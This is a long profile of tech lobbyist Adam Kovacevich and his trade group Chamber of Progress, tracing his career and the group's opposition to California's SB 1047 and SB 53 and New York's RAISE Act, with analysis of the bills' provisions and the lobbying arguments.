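# Adam Kovacevich's career and public writing on technology and AI policy

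## Career from congressional press secretary to founder of Chamber of Progress

Adam Kovacevich is an American lobbyist and the founder and chief executive of Chamber of Progress, a trade association of technology companies that calls itself center-left. He began as a press secretary to Democrats in Congress, spent about twelve years at Google, and worked briefly for the scooter company Lime before starting the association.

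Kovacevich concentrates on Democrats, while many of the technology industry's lobbies in Washington court both parties, and this focus is the main reason his views carry weight in AI policy. California and New York, which passed the first state laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, both have Democratic governors and legislatures. His group fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties and liability on developers of the largest models. In June 2026 it joined a court brief supporting the AI company Anthropic in its lawsuit against the US Department of War. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) also lists two civil-liberties organizations, the libertarian Cato Institute, and an association of First Amendment lawyers. Two days after the November 2026 midterm elections, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy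 coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, the group called on the next Congress, in which Democrats will take over the majority in January, to set those standards.

The New York Times has described Chamber of Progress as "one of the most powerful tech lobby groups", according to Kovacevich's speaker biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so he probably chose the quotation.

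### Democratic politics

Kovacevich's first job in politics was with Cal Dooley, a congressman from California's Central Valley, and he became Dooley's spokesman. Dooley helped found the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of moderate House Democrats that had 94 members by 2021. According to *House Dem Celebrates the Launch of a Big Tech Lobbying Group* (2021), from the news site Sludge, the coalition's founders wanted to move the party away from left-wing populism and toward a more business-friendly program like Bill Clinton's. Sludge also counts Kovacevich among the coalition's founding staff. But it dates the coalition to the mid-1990s, and Kovacevich was still a Harvard student in 1997, so he more likely arrived in its first years than at its start.

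The New Democrats embraced Silicon Valley early. In the Technology Policy Institute's 2022 podcast interview *Adam Kovacevich on Big Tech Through a Progressive Lens*, Kovacevich recalled their visits to HP, Cisco and Intel and called the experience "formative". He said Democrats of that period thought of technology almost as their own industry, but never thought of energy or health care that way.

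He was then a spokesman for Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, another early New Democrat, in the Senate and during Lieberman's unsuccessful run for the 2004 presidential nomination. Also in 2004, he was spokesman for Inez Tenenbaum, South Carolina's superintendent of education, who ran for the US Senate and lost.

Before joining Google, Kovacevich was also communications director of the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, and an assistant vice president at Dittus Communications, a Washington public relations firm. On the side, he created Potomac Flacks, a blog about the capital's publicists. *About Adam*, the biography on his website, dates his first advocacy campaign to Harvard, where he persuaded the university to end a ban on grapes that honored a United Farm Workers boycott. His father owned a non-union vineyard near Bakersfield. Supporters of the ban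 said it stood for farmworkers' human rights.

### Google and Lime

Kovacevich joined Google in January 2007 and rose to lead a 15-person team for US policy strategy and external affairs. By his own description, his work was largely campaigns on subjects including privacy, copyright and taxation, and partnerships with conservative, progressive, consumer and civil rights organizations. He launched Google's public policy blog in June 2007. Later he ran campaigns to win regulators' approval for the company's major acquisitions and to get surveillance and patent litigation reform through Congress.

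In the middle of his time at Google, from 2010 to 2013, Kovacevich was in charge of competition policy, according to Sludge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, was then investigating the company's search and advertising practices. Kovacevich lists "a project to conclude" that investigation first among his achievements. The FTC closed its inquiry into search results in January 2013 without bringing a case. He does not say how much of the outcome he credits to the policy campaign and how much to Google's lawyers.

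Kovacevich's antitrust work for Google included cultivating sympathetic scholars. In 2009 he emailed Joshua Wright, an antitrust law professor, to say that Google was trying to do a better job of explaining its approach to competition and would "love to chat". The Wall Street Journal described the relationship in June 2024. Wright asked Google to fund his academic work, arguing that it would benefit the company in an "unfriendly antitrust environment", and Google agreed. He later became a member of the FTC. Anyone weighing Wright's work on Google would want to know about the funding, whether it supported views he already held or bought new ones.

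On his website, Kovacevich also takes credit for starting advocacy groups to promote trust in advertising, "balanced copyright policy", the consumer benefits of disruptive technology, and the use of technology by communities of color. This part of his Google job most resembles what he did next. A separate group can make arguments that would sound self-interested coming from Google, and it can recruit allies who would hesitate to associate with the company.

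Kovacevich's task at Google changed again after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Wired reported in December 2018, in an article about leaked audio, that he was working to "build deeper relationships with conservatives" because policymakers generally saw the company as liberal. His website describes this effort as helping the policy team "pivot" from the Obama era to the Trump era. The Wall Street Journal later credited him with helping to build Google's influence operation into "one of the largest in the nation's capital". He quotes that line on his LinkedIn profile, according to a copy hosted by Icebreaker Labs.

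He left Google in 2019, the year the company overhauled its lobbying and public affairs operations. He next headed government relations for North America and Asia-Pacific at Lime, which rents out electric scooters. LegiStorm, a database that tracks former congressional staff, dates his time there from January 2020 to January 2021. His team's job was to help cities write rules that would let the company operate. In Brunswick Review's *Adam Kovacevich*, an interview from January 2022, he recalled that Lime had very early on built a database of riders whom it could ask to petition a city about scooter rules. He advised other young companies to do the same before a regulator noticed them.

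### How Chamber of Progress is set up

Sources give three dates for the founding of Chamber of Progress, which seem to mark different events. Kovacevich incorporated the group in Virginia in November 2020, when, according to LegiStorm, he was still at Lime. The Org's *Adam Kovacevich*, a career profile, gives its start date as January 2021, the month he left Lime. He announced the group publicly on March 29, 2021.

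Kovacevich has given both political and organizational reasons for founding Chamber of Progress. He told the Technology Policy Institute that in 2016 many Democrats went from seeing technology as something that had helped elect Barack Obama to seeing it as something the Russians had used to elect Trump, and he thought they were misreading their own voters. In the Brunswick interview, he complained that representatives of member companies ran several of the trade associations he had belonged to, and that these companies ended up vetoing one another. Meanwhile, public interest groups on the left were coming under pressure to refuse corporate money, which he thought left a gap on the center-left.

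The group's design follows from the second complaint. Companies fund it but have no seats on its board of directors and no vote on policy. The first board did include people close to the industry. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) lists Maura Corbett, who runs a communications firm; Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech NYC; and Marvin Ammori, a lawyer who had advised Google and Apple. A separate advisory board included Democratic state legislators from California, Colorado and New Jersey. In its own description, published in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, the group says that it does not speak for individual companies and keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree".

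Kovacevich told Brunswick Review that when he pitches companies, he says he wants them to be "70% thrilled" to have "an effective bulldog" and 30 percent grudgingly tolerant of the rest. He looks for companies that are political targets or need regulators' permission to enter a market, because companies with neither problem tend to urge an association to be cautious. Partners cannot block the group's positions, but the group chooses them for the political fights they are in and promises to fight for them.

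The companies that backed the launch included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub, Instacart, Lime, Getaround, Waymo, Wing, Zillow and Automattic. Kovacevich had previously worked for Google and Lime, and Waymo and Wing belong to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of 2021 the partners also included Apple, Lyft, Nuro, StubHub and Turo. In July 2025, Emily Birnbaum of Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were members and that Facebook's parent, Meta, had left in 2024. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a critic of the large technology companies, reproduced her article in full.

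Meta's exit is the best available test of the rule against vetoes. The company was lobbying for state laws that would make app stores, chiefly those of Apple and Google, check users' ages. Birnbaum reported that after Meta left, Chamber of Progress grew more aggressive in opposing all age verification bills. Kovacevich told her that he understood the temptation to steer policymakers toward a company's rivals, but that most legislators "don't want to intervene in a squabble between big tech giants". The group's position also differed from that of Apple and Google, which argued that individual apps were better placed to check ages. Still, the episode is consistent with both the group's claim and its critics' suspicion, because Meta could not dictate the position and the companies that stayed could accept it.

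Chamber of Progress names its partners but, by its own policy, does not disclose how much it receives from them. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues. Such organizations may lobby freely and must release an annual return showing their total revenue, but they may omit contributors' names from the public copy. The public can therefore see that Google is a backer but not what share of the budget it supplies.

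### The dispute over the word "progressive"

At the launch, Kovacevich said the group was devoted to a "progressive society, economy, workforce, and consumer climate". He promised it would work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change, as well as the industry's usual concerns, such as competition law and Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The Washington Times (2021) reported that critics on the left and right immediately objected that the group was another arm of the industry's lobby.

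Mother Jones published the fullest attack, *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan ...*, on April 9, 2021. The magazine interpreted the group's strategy as backing key pieces of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation. Sarah Miller, whose American Economic Liberties Project wants to break up the largest technology companies, called the group "kind of an astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign presented as a popular movement. She also thought it came too late, because many progressives had already decided that these companies' business models were incompatible with democracy. Mike Lux, the board chair of the advocacy group American Family Voices, said of Kovacevich that "there is no evidence that this guy is progressive". Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who sponsored antitrust legislation that the group opposed, said it was really the technology companies' Chamber of Commerce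 under a less honest name.

Some of the criticism of Kovacevich concerned his own political giving. While at Google he had donated to candidates of both parties, including Jim Jordan, the conservative Ohio congressman, and he had supported several campaigns of Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican he knew from Harvard. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has also criticized him over Jordan. Of Cotton he said, "I support him as a friend, but that doesn't mean we agree on policies." The donations are weak evidence of his convictions, because a policy executive at a company with business before both parties has a professional reason to give to both. For the same reason, they don't show that he is a progressive.

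On April 30, 2021, Politico reported on a leaked email in which a Google public affairs staffer asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress. The staffer wrote that Google was in "regular communication" with the group, and Politico called the relationship "fairly cozy". The email showed that Google, though it had no vote, was in direct contact with the group and had an interest in whom it hired. It did not show Google choosing the group's policy positions, and contact between a trade association and a company that funds it is ordinary.

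Kovacevich responded by arguing over what "progressive" means. He wanted "a healthy debate about what it means to be progressive", he said in MediaPost's *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*. He told The Hill, in remarks that PYMNTS summarized, that being center-left meant caring about progressive goals while being "not reflexively anti-business". A year later he told the Technology Policy Institute that one could be a "proud progressive Democrat" who wanted more equality and saw technology as a way to achieve it.

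Kovacevich had allies in the Democratic Party. Representative Ami Bera of California, then the New Democrat Coalition's vice chair for outreach, said in the group's first press release that his members "support innovation and common-sense regulation" and looked forward to working with it on "the next chapter of tech policy". Sludge thought it unusual for a sitting member of Congress, especially one on the House science committee, to provide a quotation for a lobbying group's launch. But New Democrats had held Bera's position since the 1990s, and Kovacevich could fairly claim to belong to that tradition in the party, though it was not the one Miller and Lux meant by "progressive".

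The two meanings conflicted most clearly over labor. In 2020 California's voters passed Proposition 22, which let companies such as Uber and DoorDash keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. In a March 2021 blog post, Kovacevich celebrated the result and blamed "purists within organized labor" for the law that the measure had undone. He has since cited the margin, about 18 points in a heavily Democratic state, as proof that legislators were following the unions rather than their voters. Gig companies had spent some $200 million on the measure, and Kovacevich dismissed criticism of that spending, according to InfluenceWatch, a database run by a conservative research center. A month after the post, when workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama voted against forming a union, Chamber of Progress presented the result as evidence that "progressive goals are being achieved without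 unionization", in a message it later deleted.

On other questions, the group takes ordinary liberal positions. Chamber of Progress has endorsed universal health care, national family leave and progressive taxation to pay for a bigger safety net, and it supported Democratic bills on voting rights. Most of these positions cost its partners little, which fits the strategy Mother Jones described, but taxes are the exception. In April 2021, the group and Kovacevich both backed a higher corporate tax rate to help fund President Biden's infrastructure plan, although companies like the group's funders would have paid part of the cost.

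## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. On March 11, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation", and the group continued to oppose it through the hearings and amendments that followed. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

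Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director for technology policy, spoke for it on the bill. He signed the March letter and joined more than a hundred engineers, founders and researchers in an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. Kovacevich is responsible for the group's position as its chief executive. He made a similar argument under his own name in Cardinal News, where he warned that an AI bill on Governor Glenn Youngkin's desk could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town".

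### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No model had reached the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

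Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so the duty did not cover copies of an openly released model on other people's machines. The developer also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the state attorney general the full version on request.

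Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the copy of the bill in AGORA's database of AI laws, also requires yearly independent audits, yearly compliance statements from a senior officer, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

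The bill defined three main kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on that same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence

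A final clause added other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Only the attorney general could sue developers over the safety rules, and could seek damages and court orders. People injured by a model gained no new right to sue, although an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could ask a court for an injunction. The main fines applied only where a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

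### The coalition's case

On August 28, the day the Assembly voted, Chamber of Progress released a joint letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names seven other signatories, including the trade association NetChoice, two Bay Area business groups, and two free-market groups, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom.

In the letter, which NetChoice (2024) also published, the signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith. They argued that it still had a basic flaw because it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. Quoting eight California members of Congress, they said it was unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do. They said the legislature could deal with misuse by holding "bad actors directly responsible".

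The signatories called the catastrophes in the bill "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties, but described the damage to California's economy as "all too real". They argued that developers would face heavy compliance costs and would not know which models the law covered, and that this uncertainty would deter investment. They added that the bill would make California more like Europe, whose technology sector they thought regulation had stunted.

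This reasoning relies on "theoretical" meaning very unlikely. If it means only that no such catastrophe has happened yet, even a small chance of one could justify considerable compliance costs. The letter contained no estimate of the chance or the costs.

### Regulating developers or punishing bad actors

Last and Lekas (2024) debated the bill in the Los Angeles Times. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, pointed out that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons were already illegal. He thought existing law lacked a way to prevent such harm, as safety testing does for cars and prescription drugs. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association replied that the bill would force developers to anticipate and prevent every possible misuse. He likened this to halting production of a medicine because someone had overdosed on it.

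Lekas overstated the duty in the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, against unreasonable risks of extreme harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that nobody would have to prove a model safe or prevent all harm. Lekas was more accurate when he said that the field had no accepted standards for measuring these risks. The bill directed developers to consider industry best practices and federal guidance, but much of that guidance did not yet exist, and a company could not be sure what a court would later call reasonable.

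The coalition's argument was strongest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Under the bill, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care over altered copies too, unless the alteration was large enough to create a new covered model. This might have discouraged companies from releasing open models, since they have little control over what others do with them.

The argument was weakest for the third kind of critical harm, in which a model causes the damage while acting with little supervision. If the user asked for something innocent, there may be no bad actor to punish.

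### Costs, startups and jail

The coalition complained that the $100 million threshold made it unclear which models the bill covered. Developers were to calculate a model's cost from the "average market prices of cloud compute", but the signatories objected that no such average exists because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. They also warned that a state agency could revise the definition of a covered model. However, the final text let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost. From 2027 the agency could change the number of computing operations in the definition, but the $100 million floor could change only with inflation. The uncertainty therefore mattered mainly to developers close to the threshold.

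Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, made a stronger claim about startups, arguing that the bill discriminated against them by treating new models more strictly than "derivative" ones built on existing models. Many startups build on other companies' models, and the bill's final text put the safety duties for those models on the original developer. A startup took on the duties only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee concluded that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs" for startups seeking to train large models.

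The group claimed that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Fortune (2024) reported in July that some people similarly feared AI regulation would advance the interests of a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. All three opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that it favored them. After Wiener adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, the company told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Startups could still have suffered indirectly if the bill had led large developers to stop sharing their models openly.

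The claim about jail had a basis in earlier versions of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. On its campaign page, the group noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, and it rejected Wiener's objection that the bill did not threaten prison. The group also suggested that a developer who failed to foresee every harm could be charged. But perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, and the coalition's letter did not mention jail.

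The campaign page also predicted that technology companies would flee the state. According to CalMatters (2024), Wiener called this argument "tired" and said that opponents' similar predictions about California's 2018 data privacy and net neutrality laws had not come true. Last added that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company could have avoided the bill only by giving up the California market, a much larger sacrifice than moving an office.

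The coalition was right on one smaller point, that the bill had scaled back its commitment to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that would give researchers access to expensive hardware. The group had praised CalCompute in March, but by August the bill promised only a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on money from a future budget.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later for reasons that overlapped only partly with the coalition's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) worried about curtailing innovation and wanted clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not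 anyone used it in a risky setting.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve". He said developers must adopt safety protocols. He also objected to the bill's size threshold, but for the opposite reason to the coalition's. He feared that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the law would give the public false confidence. Closing that gap would have meant regulating more developers.

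In his press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible if a law picks the wrong targets, which was roughly Newsom's view. Wiener's better complaint was that the governor's office could have raised these points while the legislature could still amend the bill.

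Newsom's insistence on "empirical evidence and science" was closer to the position of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, than to the coalition's letter. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she recalled arguing in her letters on the bill that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. Eight California Democrats in Congress, Google and the open-source organization Mozilla had urged a veto, according to Roll Call (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a separate coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent their own requests. Nobody can fairly credit the veto to Chamber of Progress, because so many other opponents, some of them much closer to Newsom, wanted it too. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer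 scientist with her own AI startup who had opposed the bill, to help design new safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law.

### Whether the harms were "theoretical"

Chamber of Progress criticized SB 1047 more harshly on its own than it did with the coalition. In its March letter, the group wrote of "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". After the Assembly vote, O'Boyle said in a group statement that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world".

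Wiener answered that the bill should present no issue for anyone who really thought the risks were fake. This overlooked the fact that audits and testing cost money even when they reveal no problems. He replied more directly in an interview with KQED, saying that people were already trying to attack electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them.

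*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) observed that researchers were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, but the coalition cited researchers who had concluded that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. Even if that was correct, it did not answer Wiener's concern, because a model could help a person attack a power plant without threatening humanity's survival or teaching itself anything.

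The coalition was right in 2024 that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. But the bill was aimed at models that developers had yet to build. Calling the risk "science fiction" required evidence about what those models would be able to do, and the coalition offered none in its March letter.

Even if the danger was real, SB 1047 would not necessarily have been the right remedy. The bill's pre-release duties did not apply to a model used only for training or reasonable evaluation. Protection against an accident then would have depended mainly on the earlier duties, and a written protocol can fail to foresee an accident. The bill also would not have covered a model that took less than 10^26 operations or $100 million to train, no matter how well it could hack, which was the gap Newsom had pointed out.

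## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, from opposition to praise

In late 2025, California and New York each enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chamber of Progress had opposed both bills. But on December 20, the day after Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), Kovacevich praised her for it and wrote that "CA and NY have set the standard."

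By then Hochul had negotiated a much weaker act than the one his group had opposed. She weakened it largely by copying California's law, SB 53, but the group had opposed that law too.

### SB 53

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It drew on a report that the governor's working group on frontier models published in June 2025. Large developers would have to publish their own plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, carry them out, and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not set a standard of care for developers or forbid the release of dangerous models.

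*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, calls this "a light-touch approach" and lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations took a softer position, opposing the bill unless the legislature amended it. That position let them offer to drop their opposition in return for changes, which a group that opposed the bill outright would find hard to do.

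The legislature narrowed the bill anyway. The September 5 text dropped the yearly independent audits that the committee had proposed in July, which would have started in 2030. It also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, though they still had to send the state confidential summaries.

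Another change was relevant to the coalition's old argument about punishing bad actors. Under the July text, a model's ability to carry out or assist in a cyberattack counted as dangerous. The September text covered cyberattacks only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, which excluded attacks by hackers who use a model as a tool. Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon still counted as dangerous.

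The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, describes the revised approach as "very light-touch" and lists the same two groups as opponents. It notes that some organizations may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments were less than a week old. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

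### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had worked for the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Bores said he was responding to AI companies' failure to keep the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

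On May 12, 2025, Chamber of Progress, seven other organizations and one individual wrote to the legislature's leaders to oppose the bill. The R Street Institute published the letter as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It lists Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association first and the other signatories in alphabetical order, which suggests that these two organized it.

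Much of the letter repeated the case against SB 1047, including the phrase "all too real" to describe the costs. The signatories added a comparison to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". The comparison partly weakens their argument, because carmakers are liable for accidents caused by defects.

The signatories also had objections specific to the New York bill. They said that yearly independent audits, and possibly having to get official approval, would slow an industry that improves its products by rapid testing. They thought that tying fines to a company's computing spending and headcount would penalize investment, and they warned that the bill would make New York "a de facto national regulator" of AI. They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a research project based at the state's universities, if AI models were inherently dangerous. This last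 objection was weak, since a legislature can spare a public research project the burden of complying without thinking its models harmless.

The legislature passed a revised bill on June 12, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The revision capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which addressed the objection about computing costs. Chamber of Progress still objected, saying passage would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, as National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reported on June 30.

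That was an exaggeration. The June bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation, which must have excluded nearly all of the more than 2,000 AI startups the coalition had counted in the state. The duty to keep detailed records of tests also fell only on developers above that threshold, although the law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) that it might push smaller startups and research organizations out of the market. The startups with the most to fear were those that train enormous models before they earn any money. Transformer gave the example of AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which is not based in New York.

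Chamber of Progress then asked Hochul to veto the bill, writing that it lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills.

### Hochul's rewrite

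A New York governor can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it, then sign it in return for a promise to amend it the following year. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with wording nearly identical to SB 53, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11. In her approval message, she said the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

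The sponsors won back some of their provisions, and Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19. The text she signed was still the June version, and legislators did not introduce the bill to replace it until January 6, 2026. When Kovacevich praised the agreement, its terms were not yet law.

The table below compares California's law with the New York bill before and after the final agreement. Details of the agreement come from City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), except for the fines, which come from Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025).

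| | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on training computation | Large developers, defined by revenue as in SB 53 |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety and security protocol, much of it "in detail" | A safety framework explaining in detail how they handle risks |
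| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, including when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | None | Yes, if the model poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None, but the safety plan must include a warning |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

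The largest concession was removing the release ban. Transformer had described the ban as a way of forcing companies to follow their own safety policies, because a company whose tests found an unreasonable risk would have had to hold the model back. Without it, a developer can write a permissive plan, follow it, and release a risky model without breaking the law. Removing the ban met much of the coalition's objection to regulating models before release. The audits were also removed.

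The complaint about startups had merit only for companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, and the revenue test exempts them. City & State noted that the original test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenue. The new fines are small for the companies still covered. A first violation could cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

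Another concession covered models that outsiders had altered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduced the agreed terms, which allow a developer reporting an incident with such a model to describe the limits of its knowledge. This partly answered the coalition's complaint about third parties.

Developers must still publish their safety plans and report incidents, and New York gives them a fifth of the time to report that California normally allows. New York is also creating an office to oversee developers, with broader authority than California's regulators have, according to City & State.

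The amendments also did not remove the coalition's worry about New York regulating the whole country. A company is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state, so a large state's rules affect its conduct everywhere. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as "setting de facto safety rules" for American frontier developers. Chamber of Progress had signed a warning in May against almost exactly this outcome, which Kovacevich praised in December.

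### Explaining the praise

The changes to the bill probably don't fully explain the shift from opposition to praise. The final RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than SB 53. If Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53 in mid-September, it is hard to see why a stricter version would have pleased its chief executive three months later. But this argument depends on the Assembly committee's list being up to date. The group may have dropped its objections after reading the September amendments, in which case Hochul's rewrite could explain much more.

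His words fit better with the view that a shared standard is valuable. A near copy of SB 53 in New York added little to the costs of companies that already had to comply with California's law, whereas the June bill would have given them a second, quite different set of rules. Hochul promoted the law on this basis, with CIO Dive quoting her description of it as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that the two laws overwhelmingly converged, though they differed in "minor but meaningful ways".

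Other parts of the industry reacted similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the New York law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Tech:NYC (2025), a local trade group, had said in June that the RAISE Act and several other bills "would squander our state's position as a leader in AI". After the signing, it thanked Hochul and said of the alignment, "That coordination matters." Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, had been on the first board of Chamber of Progress.

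In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network appreciated the amendments but complained that the law "adds to a growing patchwork" of state rules for small developers to navigate. Kovacevich was evidently more willing than some of his former allies to treat two similar state laws as a standard.

He may also have been making the best of a defeat. By October, insiders thought an outright veto was unlikely, especially since SB 53 had become law, and polling showed that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. The realistic choice was between a law like SB 53 and a stricter one. A lobbyist who works mainly with Democrats also has little to gain from attacking a Democratic governor over a law she has just signed, and could earn some goodwill by thanking her for weakening it. He could have had this motive and still sincerely preferred a single standard, and his December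 remark is too short to distinguish the two.

"Set the standard" is also ambiguous. Bores told City & State that New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". Kovacevich may instead have meant that other states should copy these two laws and go no further. If so, he had changed his tactics more than his aim, which was still to limit what states require of developers.

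States can reach a single standard by copying one another, but Congress could also impose one through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's joint letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, asked for temporary preemption while lawmakers developed a national framework.

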